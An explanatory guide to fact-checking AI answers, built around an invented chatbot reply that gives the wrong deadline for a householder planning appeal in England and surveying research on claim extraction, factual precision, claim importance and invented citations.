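# Checking the most consequential claim in an AI answer against its evidence

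## What it means to check a claim against its evidence

Checking a claim against its evidence means finding a document or record that could show the claim right or wrong, and comparing the two. This is hard with AI answers mainly because they contain so many claims. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI search tools, can put thirty claims into one paragraph, some with links and some without, and a person who wants to act on the paragraph rarely has time to check them all. Most checks are therefore spot-checks of one or a few claims. A spot-check is most useful on a consequential claim, meaning one that, if false, would change the reader's decision or overturn the answer's conclusion.

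Planning appeals in England make a convenient example, because the rules are public and a date decides the matter. Suppose a woman applied in March 2026 for permission to build a rear extension on her house. The council refused, in a letter dated 11 May. On 7 September she asks an AI system whether she can still appeal, and it returns this:

> Yes, you can still appeal. The deadline is six months from the date on the council's decision letter, and there is no fee. You will need to send a copy of the letter. Only the person who made the application can appeal. If the council's unreasonable behaviour has cost you money, you can apply for an award of costs.

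This answer is a made-up example with a deliberate mistake in it. No AI system wrote it, but the law and the web pages discussed around it are real.

Four of the answer's six claims hold up. *Appeal against a planning decision*, a page on the British government's website, GOV.UK, confirms that appealing is free and that the applicant must send the decision letter. The *Procedural Guide* of the Planning Inspectorate, which decides nearly all planning appeals in England, supports the claims about who may appeal and about costs.

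The deadline is wrong for her. Under the same guide, the Inspectorate must receive an appeal against the refusal of a householder application within 12 weeks of the date on the decision notice. A householder application is one for work on an existing house or in its grounds, such as an extension, a garage or a porch. Her 12 weeks began on 11 May and ended on 3 August, five weeks before she asked. The "yes" at the top of the answer is therefore wrong too, and if she trusted it, she could spend the autumn preparing an appeal that the Inspectorate would turn away.

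The mistake is easy to miss partly because six months is the correct limit for most other planning applications. It also applies to a householder who objects to the conditions on a permission, or whose council never reached a decision. The owner of a flat does not use the householder route, according to Planning Portal, a website for planning applications. The limit is eight weeks for advertisements, and often 28 days where the council has served an enforcement notice (a formal order against a breach of planning rules) over the same development.

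The Secretary of State can extend a missed deadline under article 37 of *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015*, which sets the 12-week and six-month limits. But according to *Notification to be sent to applicant*, the standard text that councils send with a refusal, ministers will not normally do so unless special circumstances excuse the delay. A careful answer to her question would have been "almost certainly not".

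### Claim, source, support and truth

A claim is a statement in an answer that could be true or false and that evidence could support or contradict, such as "There is no fee" but not "Good luck with your extension."

The cited source is the document the answer gives for a claim, usually through a link. The primary source is the document or record where the fact originates. For the appeal deadline, the primary source is the 2015 Order. GOV.UK pages, the Inspectorate's guide and several hundred council websites only restate the deadline, with varying care.

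A source supports a claim if someone who had read only that source would be justified in asserting the whole claim, at its full strength and scope. A page about appeal documents that never mentions a time limit leaves the deadline claim unsupported, while a page that gives 12 weeks for householder refusals contradicts it. Calling the claim false goes further than either finding, because it means the claim does not match the facts, which here are the law in force on the day she asks.

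A source can support a false claim, though people easily treat support as proof of truth. The simplest case is an old page. On 5 September 2003 the government cut the time limit for planning appeals from six months to three, as a minister explained in a written answer in Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament. By 2009 the rules had changed again, and *The Town and Country Planning (General Development Procedure) (Amendment) (England) Order 2009* gave householders 12 weeks and everyone else six months. A web page from early 2003 that gave six months for every refusal, including house extensions, was correct when it was written. If that page were still online and the AI answer linked to it, it would fully support the answer's deadline claim even though the claim is false.

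A source can also lead to that result without being old. Knowsley Council's *How to appeal a planning decision* gives six months from the date on the decision notice, and its section on deadlines doesn't mention householders. Anyone who read only that section could reasonably conclude that the woman has until November.

Even the government's own page for householders has contained an error. In December 2025, *Appeal a householder planning decision* gave the 12-week limit correctly. But for an enforcement notice that arrives after the refusal, it set the limit at 28 days from the notice or six months from the decision letter, whichever is sooner. The standard refusal text and the Order both give householders 12 weeks from the decision letter, not six months. If a council served its notice four months after refusing an extension, the GOV.UK page would suggest that the owner had four weeks to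 appeal when her deadline had already passed.

A claim can also be true when its cited source doesn't support it. Suppose the answer backed the true claim "There is no fee" with a link to a GOV.UK page that lists only time limits. Or suppose someone corrected the deadline to 12 weeks but left the link to the Knowsley page, which contradicts it. A checker who relied only on the linked page would accept the original, wrong deadline and reject the corrected one.

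Comparing a claim with its cited source shows whether the answer reports that source faithfully. Someone about to act on the claim also needs to know whether the source is right, which usually requires checking the primary source.

### Where the method comes from

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed an earlier, formal version of the test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* that a system produces with a passage *P* counts as attributable if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", understood as of a given time.

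Much of their work went into defining *s*. Their main example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, where the system's second reply is "he was 25 years old". An annotator can't check those words alone against a source, so they first have to expand them into a sentence that stands by itself, "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) then supports the statement, because the definition allows simple inference such as arithmetic. Similarly, a page that gives a six-month limit can support "you can still appeal" when combined with the date on the woman's letter.

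Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a two-stage task, with five human judges per example. The judges first saw the output without its source and decided whether they could understand it, because seeing the source might have made them too forgiving of vague wording. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. An output failed if it had misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly altered detail. For example, "six months from the day the letter arrived" would fail if the source page counts from the date on the letter.

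The standard deliberately does not assess whether a claim is true. It takes the source as given and leaves source quality to other measures. An output fails as a whole if any part is unsupported, which is strict but not very informative about an answer with six claims.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with that last problem by splitting. Their method breaks a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks every one against a chosen body of reference material. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, labels the two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. For a response *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is a plain fraction:

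f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

A system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. The planning answer scores 4/6, or about 67%, when *C* is the Order and the official guidance. The deadline and the fee count equally toward that score. FActScore measures only precision, so a system can raise its score by writing less.

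The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether *C* supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the material in *C* does not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose short biographies and Wikipedia because the pair fits these assumptions reasonably well. Planning guidance fits them less well, as the two official versions of the enforcement rule show.

In the original study, human annotators checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the procedure of splitting a text and verifying the pieces has held up better than the scores.

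### Why nobody checks everything

The biographies in that study averaged between 110 and 155 words and contained between 26 and 41 atomic facts each. If it takes five minutes to find and read a source for one claim, checking the planning answer takes half an hour. Checking a biography with 35 facts, which most people can read in under a minute, takes almost three hours.

Five minutes is an assumption, and the paid annotators were much faster. They took roughly 10 to 16 minutes per biography, or less than half a minute per fact, judging by the cost of $4 per biography at $15 to $25 an hour. But they worked under very favourable conditions, because a model had drafted the list of facts and they knew that any evidence would be in the English Wikipedia. Even at that pace, people would have needed at least 1,000 hours to check the 6,500 biographies that Min and colleagues scored by machine.

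A reader with a planning question has no single article to consult, and even a minor claim can take time to check. For example, the claim "Only the person who made the application can appeal" appears almost word for word in the *Procedural Guide*. *Appeal against a householder planning decision*, a newer GOV.UK page, also allows an appeal on behalf of someone else. The two are probably consistent, with an agent acting in the applicant's name, but confirming this takes a while. The answer makes no difference to the woman, because she is the applicant.

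The number of citations in an answer doesn't show whether they support a claim. Six council pages that give six months may all be based on one piece of general guidance, which would make them a single source, and possibly none of them mentions householders. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that PerplexityAI attached references to its biographies, but that the references had little correlation with factual precision.

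A current official page can still mislead if it doesn't cover the case in question. The Planning Inspectorate's *Planning appeals* (2015), the web page that carries the *Procedural Guide*, shows an update from July 2026, but the guide covers only applications dated up to 31 March 2026. Most later applications follow a new route for written appeals. If the woman had applied a month later, a link to this guide would have looked official and recent but led to the wrong document. The deadline seems not to have changed. Cheltenham Borough Council's *Planning appeals* directs people to separate services for applications before and after the 31 March cutoff, and it still gives householders 12 weeks.

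### The steps, and who carries them out

The task runs in this order:

1. Break the answer into claims.
2. Pick the claim on which the conclusion most depends, and word it so that it stands alone. "The deadline is six months" becomes "An applicant in England has six months from the date on the decision letter to appeal against the refusal of a householder application."
3. Find the source that could confirm or refute it. The link in the answer is one candidate and the primary source is another.
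4. Read the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, including its date and the cases it covers.
5. Record whether the source supports the claim, fails to establish it or contradicts it. Record separately whether the claim is true, if the evidence settles that.
6. Decide what the result means for the rest of the answer, and what to do next.

A reader who is about to act has one answer to check and one decision to make, so she goes through these steps once, often in her head. She cares whether the claim is true, so her third step should end at the law or at official guidance that covers her case. If the woman had asked in June, ten minutes with the *Procedural Guide* would have saved her appeal.

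An evaluator, someone who scores a system over hundreds of answers, needs verdicts that another person would reproduce. That is why Rashkin and colleagues wrote detailed instructions and put five judges on each example. Min and colleagues had two annotators label a tenth of their material, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Evaluators often fix the reference material beforehand, which makes the work repeatable and makes the result depend on what that material contains.

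The third possibility is a program. Min and colleagues built one that splits a text into atomic facts, retrieves passages from the knowledge source and uses a language model to judge whether those passages support each fact. They reported an error rate below 2% against human scoring. That figure is for a system's overall score, in which wrongly passed and wrongly failed facts cancel out, so it does not show that the verdict on any single claim is reliable.

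## Choosing the claim to check and wording it

A check helps only if the claim being checked matters. If the woman whose extension was refused had spent ten minutes checking the fee, she would have confirmed that appeals are free and kept preparing an appeal whose deadline had passed five weeks earlier.

A reader can use two tests to find the consequential claims in an answer. She can suppose that a claim is false and ask whether she would act differently. She can also cross the claim out and ask whether the answer's conclusion still follows from the rest.

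The deadline claim is consequential on both tests. If the limit is shorter than six months, she may have to drop the appeal, and nothing else in the answer shows that 7 September is early enough. The instruction to send a copy of the letter matters on neither test, because if it were wrong, she would only attach an unnecessary document.

The tests sometimes pick out different claims. The claim about costs does nothing to support the "yes" at the top of the answer, but it could persuade her to hire a planning consultant in the hope that the council will pay the bill. (This is unlikely under the *Procedural Guide*, because everyone normally pays their own expenses and an award requires unreasonable behaviour that directly caused unnecessary expense.) Or she might already have decided to send the council a smaller design, which the guide recommends when a change would overcome the reasons for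 refusal. The deadline would then have no effect on what she did, although the answer's conclusion would still depend on it. A reader should check the claim that matters most to her own decision, but an evaluator usually doesn't know what the reader will do and has to choose based on the answer's conclusion.

The claim to look up is usually a fact that the conclusion depends on, since the conclusion is rarely written down anywhere. No document states whether this woman can still appeal. That depends on the length of the time limit and the date on her letter. She already has the letter, so the claim to look up is the length of the time limit.

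### When a check is worth its cost

The two tests sort claims, but deciding whether a check is worth the trouble takes an expected-value calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, *r* the chance that a check catches the error in time to avoid that loss, and *c* the resources the check uses.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is p × L. If she does, she pays c in any case, and she still suffers the loss when the claim is wrong and the check misses it. Her expected loss is then c + p × (1 − r) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

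p × L × r > c

Suppose she also asks how long an appeal takes, and the system replies that written appeals take about 24 weeks. That was the median in June 2025 (Planning Inspectorate, 2025). A year later the Planning Inspectorate (2026) reported 18 weeks, and its figures for householder appeals decided in September 2026 give a median of 12. A system that relies on year-old text will often get a number like this wrong.

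The values below are guesses, with all losses and costs in minutes of her time.

| Claim | p | L | r | p × L × r | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline is six months | 0.10 | 1,800 | 0.9 | 162 | 10 |
| There is no fee | 0.02 | 60 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Written appeals take about 24 weeks | 0.70 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 5 |

If the deadline is wrong, she would waste 30 hours on a hopeless appeal. If there is an unexpected fee, she would lose an hour, because she would discover it when she submitted the form. If the decision time is wrong, she would have to send her builder a second message. The deadline is the only one of these claims worth checking, even though the decision time is seven times as likely to be wrong.

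Nobody knows p this precisely, so it helps to calculate how high p must be for the deadline check to be worthwhile. The threshold is c ÷ (L × r), which is 10 ÷ 1,620, or about 0.6%. She should therefore check the deadline unless she is more than 99% sure that it is right. Even if the guess of 30 hours is five times too high, the check is worthwhile at any p above roughly 3%.

How much she loses also depends on when she asks. By September, catching the mistake spares her the work but is too late to save the appeal. In June it would have done both, provided her supporting documents also arrived within the time limit.

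The source she chooses affects both r and c. If she checks the deadline on the Knowsley page, which repeats the mistake, r is close to zero, whereas with the official guide it is close to one. The refusal letter may be the easiest source to check. *Model notification notice to be sent to an applicant*, the government's template, has alternative sentences for the different time limits, so a letter that correctly follows the template will give the limit that applies to her.

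The rule assumes that a check never condemns a true claim. If it does so with probability *a*, and each false alarm costs *F*, the condition becomes

p × L × r > c + (1 − p) × a × F

F can be as large as L. Someone who wrongly concluded in June that it was too late to appeal would give up an appeal she could have made. A careful person with the official guide open will rarely make that mistake, but automated checks raise false alarms much more often.

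Checking the most consequential claim helps a reader who has to make a decision. Someone who wants to estimate how many of an answer's claims are wrong should check a random sample of them instead.

### Having a model label the claims

An evaluator with thousands of answers can't ask what each reader stands to lose. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to pick out the important claims instead.

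Their method, VITAL, first splits an answer into small claims, as FActScore does. The model then receives the question and the claims, ranks the claims by importance and labels each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". A vital claim is essential to answering the question. The model must ignore whether the claims are correct, because a wrong reply to the question is still the most important claim in the answer. A checker model then checks every claim against reference documents. VITAL's precision score is the share of vital claims that the documents support. The method also raises a yes-or-no flag if any vital claim lacks support.

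Wanner and colleagues built VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 questions from six existing datasets, to test these measures. Of the questions, 3,000 have a single answer, such as the name of Geronimo's tribe, and 3,733 are open-ended, such as a request for someone's biography. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote a paragraph in reply to each question. It then made two altered copies of each reply, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. In the falsified reply about Geronimo, he is a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, and the other sentences are unchanged.

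| | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-answer questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Flag for any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| **Open-ended questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Precision on vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Flag for any unsupported vital claim | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

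On single-answer questions, the falsified replies gave the wrong answer to what the user asked, but FActScore fell by only six points, while precision on vital claims fell by 24. Most of the difference arises because the second measure counts fewer claims. These replies contained about 22 claims on average, of which four or five were vital. One false claim in 22 lowers the score by 4.5 points, while one in four or five lowers it by at least 20.

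The flag was the most sensitive measure, firing on 89.5% of the falsified replies. But it also fired on 45.0% of the unaltered ones, and it is hard to tell how many of those were false alarms. GPT-4o may have got some of those questions wrong in the first place. In other cases, the reference documents may not have contained the answer, or the checker model may have misread them. Wanner and colleagues assumed that the documents paired with each question were accurate and relevant, so their figures don't separate these causes.

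If each vital claim had an independent 72.8% chance of being supported, the flag would have fired on nearly three-quarters of the unaltered replies. It fired on fewer than half, so the unsupported claims must cluster in the same replies. That would happen if some replies were wrong throughout, or if the documents for some questions didn't contain the answer.

Suppose that one answer in ten has a false key fact, and that the two rates are accurate. Out of 1,000 answers, the flag would appear on about 90 of the 100 bad ones and 405 of the 900 good ones, so only 18% of the flagged answers would be bad. Among the 505 answers without a flag, about ten would be bad, or 2%. An evaluator therefore learns more from the absence of a flag than from its presence. If some of the unaltered replies were actually wrong, this calculation understates how good the flag is. A false-alarm rate of 45% may be tolerable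 when the only consequence of a flag is that a person looks at the answer for two minutes, but it is far too high for a program that deletes flagged answers.

The 89.5% may also overstate how well the method works. The instructions for falsifying a reply suggested that the change would most likely be in the first sentence, where the answer to a simple question usually appears. Many real mistakes are harder to spot, such as the deadline error in the planning answer, which uses a real rule for the wrong kind of application.

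Open-ended questions gave weaker results. The unaltered replies had about 11 vital claims out of 29, so one false claim had less effect on the score, and there were more chances to flag an unaltered answer. Wanner and colleagues point out that what matters most in a biography is unclear, since a person's occupation, achievements and birthplace all belong there.

A model assigns the labels, and it can label the same claim differently in different replies. For a question about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labelled two claims in the unaltered reply vital, one for each songwriter, and labelled the claim that the duo wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston "okay". In the falsified reply, it labelled that same claim vital. GPT-4o also wrote the replies, altered them, split them into claims and judged the support for each claim, so a blind spot in that model could affect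 every stage. A newer model might label more consistently and produce a different false-alarm rate, but the effect of the denominator would remain.

### Other ways to weight claims

Removing the key fact barely changed any of the precision scores, and the flag even fired slightly less often. This is because precision depends only on what an answer contains. If the planning answer had left out the deadline, its remaining details would all have been true, and checking them would not have shown that the most important one was missing.

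Search engine researchers have a method for finding what an answer omits. Wanner and colleagues recount that Ellen Voorhees introduced "nuggets" in 2003 for a public evaluation of question-answering systems. A nugget is a small piece of information that helps to answer a question. Assessors gather nuggets from a pool of relevant documents and mark each as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is welcome but unnecessary. Later researchers combined several assessors' votes to grade importance more finely, and a recent system called AutoNuggetizer uses a language model for the whole process. Nuggets are chosen for the question before anyone reads the answer, whereas FActScore and VITAL's precision score take their claims from the answer itself.

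Wanner and colleagues used AutoNuggetizer to measure omissions. On single-answer questions, removing the key fact cut the share of vital nuggets that the replies covered from 52% to 27%, and raised the share of replies missing at least one vital nugget from 54.3% to 68.1%. On open-ended questions, 87.2% of replies already missed at least one vital nugget before the removal, and that share rose only to 91.2%. But a reply to an open-ended question, such as a biography, can be good without matching everything in a particular set of documents.

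Agreement among models may also indicate how important a claim is. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about China's largest ethnic minority to show why claims need different weights. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population. Another names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one false claim out of four, so they get the same score if all claims are weighted equally.

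In Ning and colleagues' system, three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) each write a reference answer. A claim gets a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two and 2 if it appears in one. Two people rated answers to 50 questions, and their ratings correlated with the weighted score at 0.701 (p = 0.036). Those two numbers fit a comparison of nine data points, the same as the number of models tested, so the evidence is weaker than 50 questions might suggest. The correlation is also for the complete score, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

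Weighting claims by agreement could fail in the planning example, because models tend to agree on the general rule but are more likely to differ on whether to mention an exception. All three might write that appeals have a six-month limit, while only one might add that the limit for refused householder applications is 12 weeks. The exception would then get the lowest weight, although it decides this woman's case.

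Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, brought importance into the measurement of omissions. Their program retrieves documents about a question and extracts facts from them. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is among the facts available). After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the importance of a fact *f* is

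imp(f) = α × relevance + β × salience

where α and β set the balance between the two. In the main comparison both equal 1. The recall score adds up the importance of the facts that an answer covers and divides by the total importance of all the facts that it should cover.

Across six models and three sets of questions, answers covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. Relevance alone often predicted poorly which fact would come first in an answer, and salience alone predicted this about as well as the two combined. Relevance mattered more for the full list.

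The absolute scores may be unreliable. On biographies of the 183 people Min and colleagues had used, no model's precision exceeded 14.1%, far below older systems' scores in 2023. The retrieved evidence was probably sparse, since "not supported" was the most common verdict for every model. On one of the three question sets, half of the models did better on recall than on precision, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision.

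Professional fact-checkers face the same choice with speeches and news stories. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reviews the criteria that researchers have used to model which claims merit checking, including public interest, potential harm and relevance to a topic such as the environment. Metropolitansky and Larson regard such judgements as subjective, and their own tool tests only whether evidence could settle a claim. Of these criteria, potential harm comes closest to L in the rule above, though the woman needs to know about harm to herself rather than the harm to the public that fact-checkers have to consider.

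### Importance to the question and cost to the reader

VITAL would very likely label the deadline vital, because she asked whether she could still appeal. Suppose she had instead asked which documents to send, and the answer had listed them and mentioned at the end that she had six months. The documents would then be vital and the deadline background, even though she would lose just as much from a wrong deadline.

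Even the most vital claim can also have little consequence for the reader. Someone who asks about Geronimo's tribe out of curiosity loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong. And if the owner of a flat received the same planning answer after a refusal, the six-month limit would be right for him. The question and answer are identical in the two planning cases, so a label based only on those texts can't distinguish the two readers.

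The instructions Jafari and colleagues gave their model have the same limit. A fact gets the top salience score if "leaving it out would seriously harm the answer". Wanner and colleagues considered giving each claim a numerical weight, but left open where the weights should come from, since they would have to reflect what users care about.

For a long answer, vital claims are still a sensible place to start. The reader then has to add any claim that would lead her to spend money, sign something or miss a deadline, wherever it appears.

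### Restoring the context

The claim "The deadline is six months" needs the context that ties it to her appeal before it is checked, because plenty of sources confirm that deadline for other people's appeals.

Claimify, the tool that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, restores context automatically. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences and removes material that no evidence could confirm or refute. It then looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year. Grammar can also be ambiguous. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each.

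Claimify keeps an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The last step rewrites what remains as claims that stand alone, with inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Readers can see from the brackets which words the tool has added and may have got wrong.

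Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. Claimify dropped 3.2% of sentences as too ambiguous and extracted 12,406 claims, 99.0% of which followed from the original text. The figure was 99.2% for VeriScore, and 96.6% and 89.1% for two other methods. GPT-4o also judged whether each claim followed from the text, and its judgements matched the researchers' on 75 of the 80 claims they labelled. Claimify was the most accurate method at identifying whether a sentence contained a checkable claim, at 91.8% against 81.6% for the next best.

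It is harder to judge by eye whether a claim has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. When they searched with Google, Claimify's claims passed this test 80.6% of the time, against about 78% for the other methods. In 11.5% of cases, the evidence supported one version but not the other.

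In a further 7.9% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" was extracted from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim would then pass on evidence about the wrong man.

The ambiguity step's contribution is less clear. Without it, the share of claims that followed from the text fell only to 98.3%, and the context results did not change significantly. The main loss was in coverage, which fell from 83.7% to 75.9%. Coverage is a combined score for keeping checkable information and leaving out the rest. How accurately Claimify detects ambiguity has not been measured.

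Metropolitansky and Larson also describe a gap that Claimify may not detect. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, but nobody can check it without knowing the period. The deadline claim has a similar gap, because "six months" is clear but the kind of application is missing. If the woman's question didn't mention an extension, Claimify couldn't recover the word "householder" from the conversation, so she would have to add it from her own papers.

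Leaving it out could also give her the right verdict based on a rule that doesn't apply to houses. A search for planning appeal deadlines might lead her to *Appeal against a minor commercial development decision*, a GOV.UK page about shop fronts and security shutters. That page also gives a 12-week deadline, so she would reject the six-month claim.

### Compounds, presuppositions and qualifiers

The deadline sentence makes one claim about the length, six months, and another about the starting point, the date on the letter. The starting point is right. Someone who finds a page that confirms it could easily think she has confirmed the whole sentence, so she should check the length separately.

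However, splitting has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson start with "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" and show that it could be split all the way down to "California exists". They did not evaluate claims on how small they were, partly because earlier studies had not found that smaller claims consistently improved fact-checking. A workable rule is to split a claim where one part could be true and another false, and to stop before the parts become too trivial to be wrong.

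Claims also contain assumptions. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A checker might go straight to the list of winners and miss the assumption that there was an Oscar in 1928, when the first Oscars took place in 1929. In their method, a model turns a claim into questions and then rewrites the questions to remove any assumptions. "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" becomes "Was there an Oscar in 1928?", followed by "If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it?" Another model then judges the claim using the questions and the evidence.

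They tested this on scientific claims from the BioNLI dataset and Wikipedia claims from the WiCE dataset, using three prompts for the judging model. Compared with a model that judged the claims directly, the full method raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) by 0.7 to 5.4 points on the full BioNLI set and by 1.6 to 3.0 points on WiCE. It also made the result depend less on the prompt. On BioNLI, the gap between the best and worst prompts shrank from 5.2 points to 1.8.

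Most of that improvement came from asking questions at all. Removing the presuppositions added at most one point on BioNLI and lowered accuracy on WiCE for two of the three prompts, although Roy Dipta and Ferraro describe the benefit as consistent. They also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. Removing presuppositions makes sense, but the evidence that it helps a model is weak.

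For the woman, it quickly exposes the mistake. "The deadline is six months" assumes that planning appeals have a single deadline. She would first ask whether they do, and the *Procedural Guide* shows that they don't, in a table of nine combinations of appeal type and circumstance. She then has to ask which row covers a refused house extension, and after that whether anything shortens the limit, such as an enforcement notice.

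A reworded claim must also keep the strength of the original. If the answer had given the deadline as "usually six months", a checker who dropped "usually" would find the claim false even though the original sentence was true. But a true statement about most appeals doesn't settle the woman's. She should then check a different claim, that the usual limit applies to a refused householder application, and record that the answer never said so. A checker also shouldn't add a qualifier out of charity, because that hides a real mistake in the answer.

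### Deciding beforehand what would refute it

People read more generously once they have a source in front of them. A reader can guard against this, much as Rashkin and colleagues did with their judges, by writing down the claim, and what would count against it, before she opens any page. For the deadline, her note might look like this:

Suppose the claim to check is "On 7 September 2026, the time limit for an appeal [against a refusal in May 2026 of a householder application made in England in March 2026] is six months from the date on the decision letter." A law or official guidance refutes this claim if it is in force for such applications and gives a different limit. It supports the claim if it gives six months and clearly covers refused householder applications. A page leaves the claim open if it gives six months without mentioning householders, or if it covers a different kind of application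 or a different period.

The last line keeps the checker from mistaking the Knowsley page for confirmation, which would otherwise be very easy to do because the page displays the expected number in large type.

The "yes" at the top of the answer needs its own condition, because it could be right even if the deadline claim were false. If the true limit were five months, for example, she could still appeal until 11 October. By 7 September, exactly 17 weeks had passed since the date on her letter, so any limit shorter than that, such as the real one, would make the "yes" false too.

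## Finding the source that could confirm or refute the claim

Once the reader has written down the claim and what would refute it, she needs a document that can settle the matter. If the answer gives a source, she can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Is it the document that the answer names?
3. Is it current for her case?
4. Is it the primary source, or does it restate one?
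5. Does an independent source agree?

Opening the cited link comes first because it takes seconds, while finding an independent source can take an hour. If the cited source doesn't exist or is a different document, the claim may still be true, but she has to find a source for it herself, as she would for the planning answer, which had no links.

### Dead links and invented links

If a link leads to an error page, the page has probably disappeared or the AI system made up the address. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, can often show which. If it holds a copy, the page was real, and the reader can check the claim against the copy.

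Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, applied this test on a large scale. They took existing answers by ten AI systems to 100 research questions and had a program request every link. A link counted as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, except for one error code that usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the link as stale, and otherwise as hallucinated, or invented. Their results for five of the ten systems were:

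| System | Links | Dead | Of all links: invented | Of all links: stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Google's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The counts for all ten systems add up to 23,269 links, although the paper's abstract gives 53,090.

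Research agents, which search and read over many steps before they write, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. This difference doesn't show that agents in general invent more links, because Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search systems.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so a real page that it never saved counts as invented once it goes offline. The method can also miss invented links, because some websites redirect any unknown address to their home page, which makes an invented link appear to work.

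GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a total of 168,021 links in response to expert-written questions from 32 fields. About 8.2% of the links were dead. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, of which about four were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of dead links ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a short program that tests links, and let them correct their citations before finishing an answer. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model, from as much as 16.0% for GPT-5.1. Between 10% and 20% of links remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visitors. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer system that tests its own links may rarely show a dead one. Even when a link works, the page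 may not support the claim.

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 covered 250 responses from chatbots from February 2025, so its results describe older systems. It found a median reference completeness of 40%. An incomplete reference is harder to trace but can still point to a real document, so this figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots invented references.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes the other test, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. For 154 of its 200 prompts, xAI's Grok 3 gave a citation that led to an error page.

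### When the reference leads to a different document

An AI system can cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real one with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these as separate failures. To catch either one, the reader opens the reference and compares its title, author and date with those in the answer.

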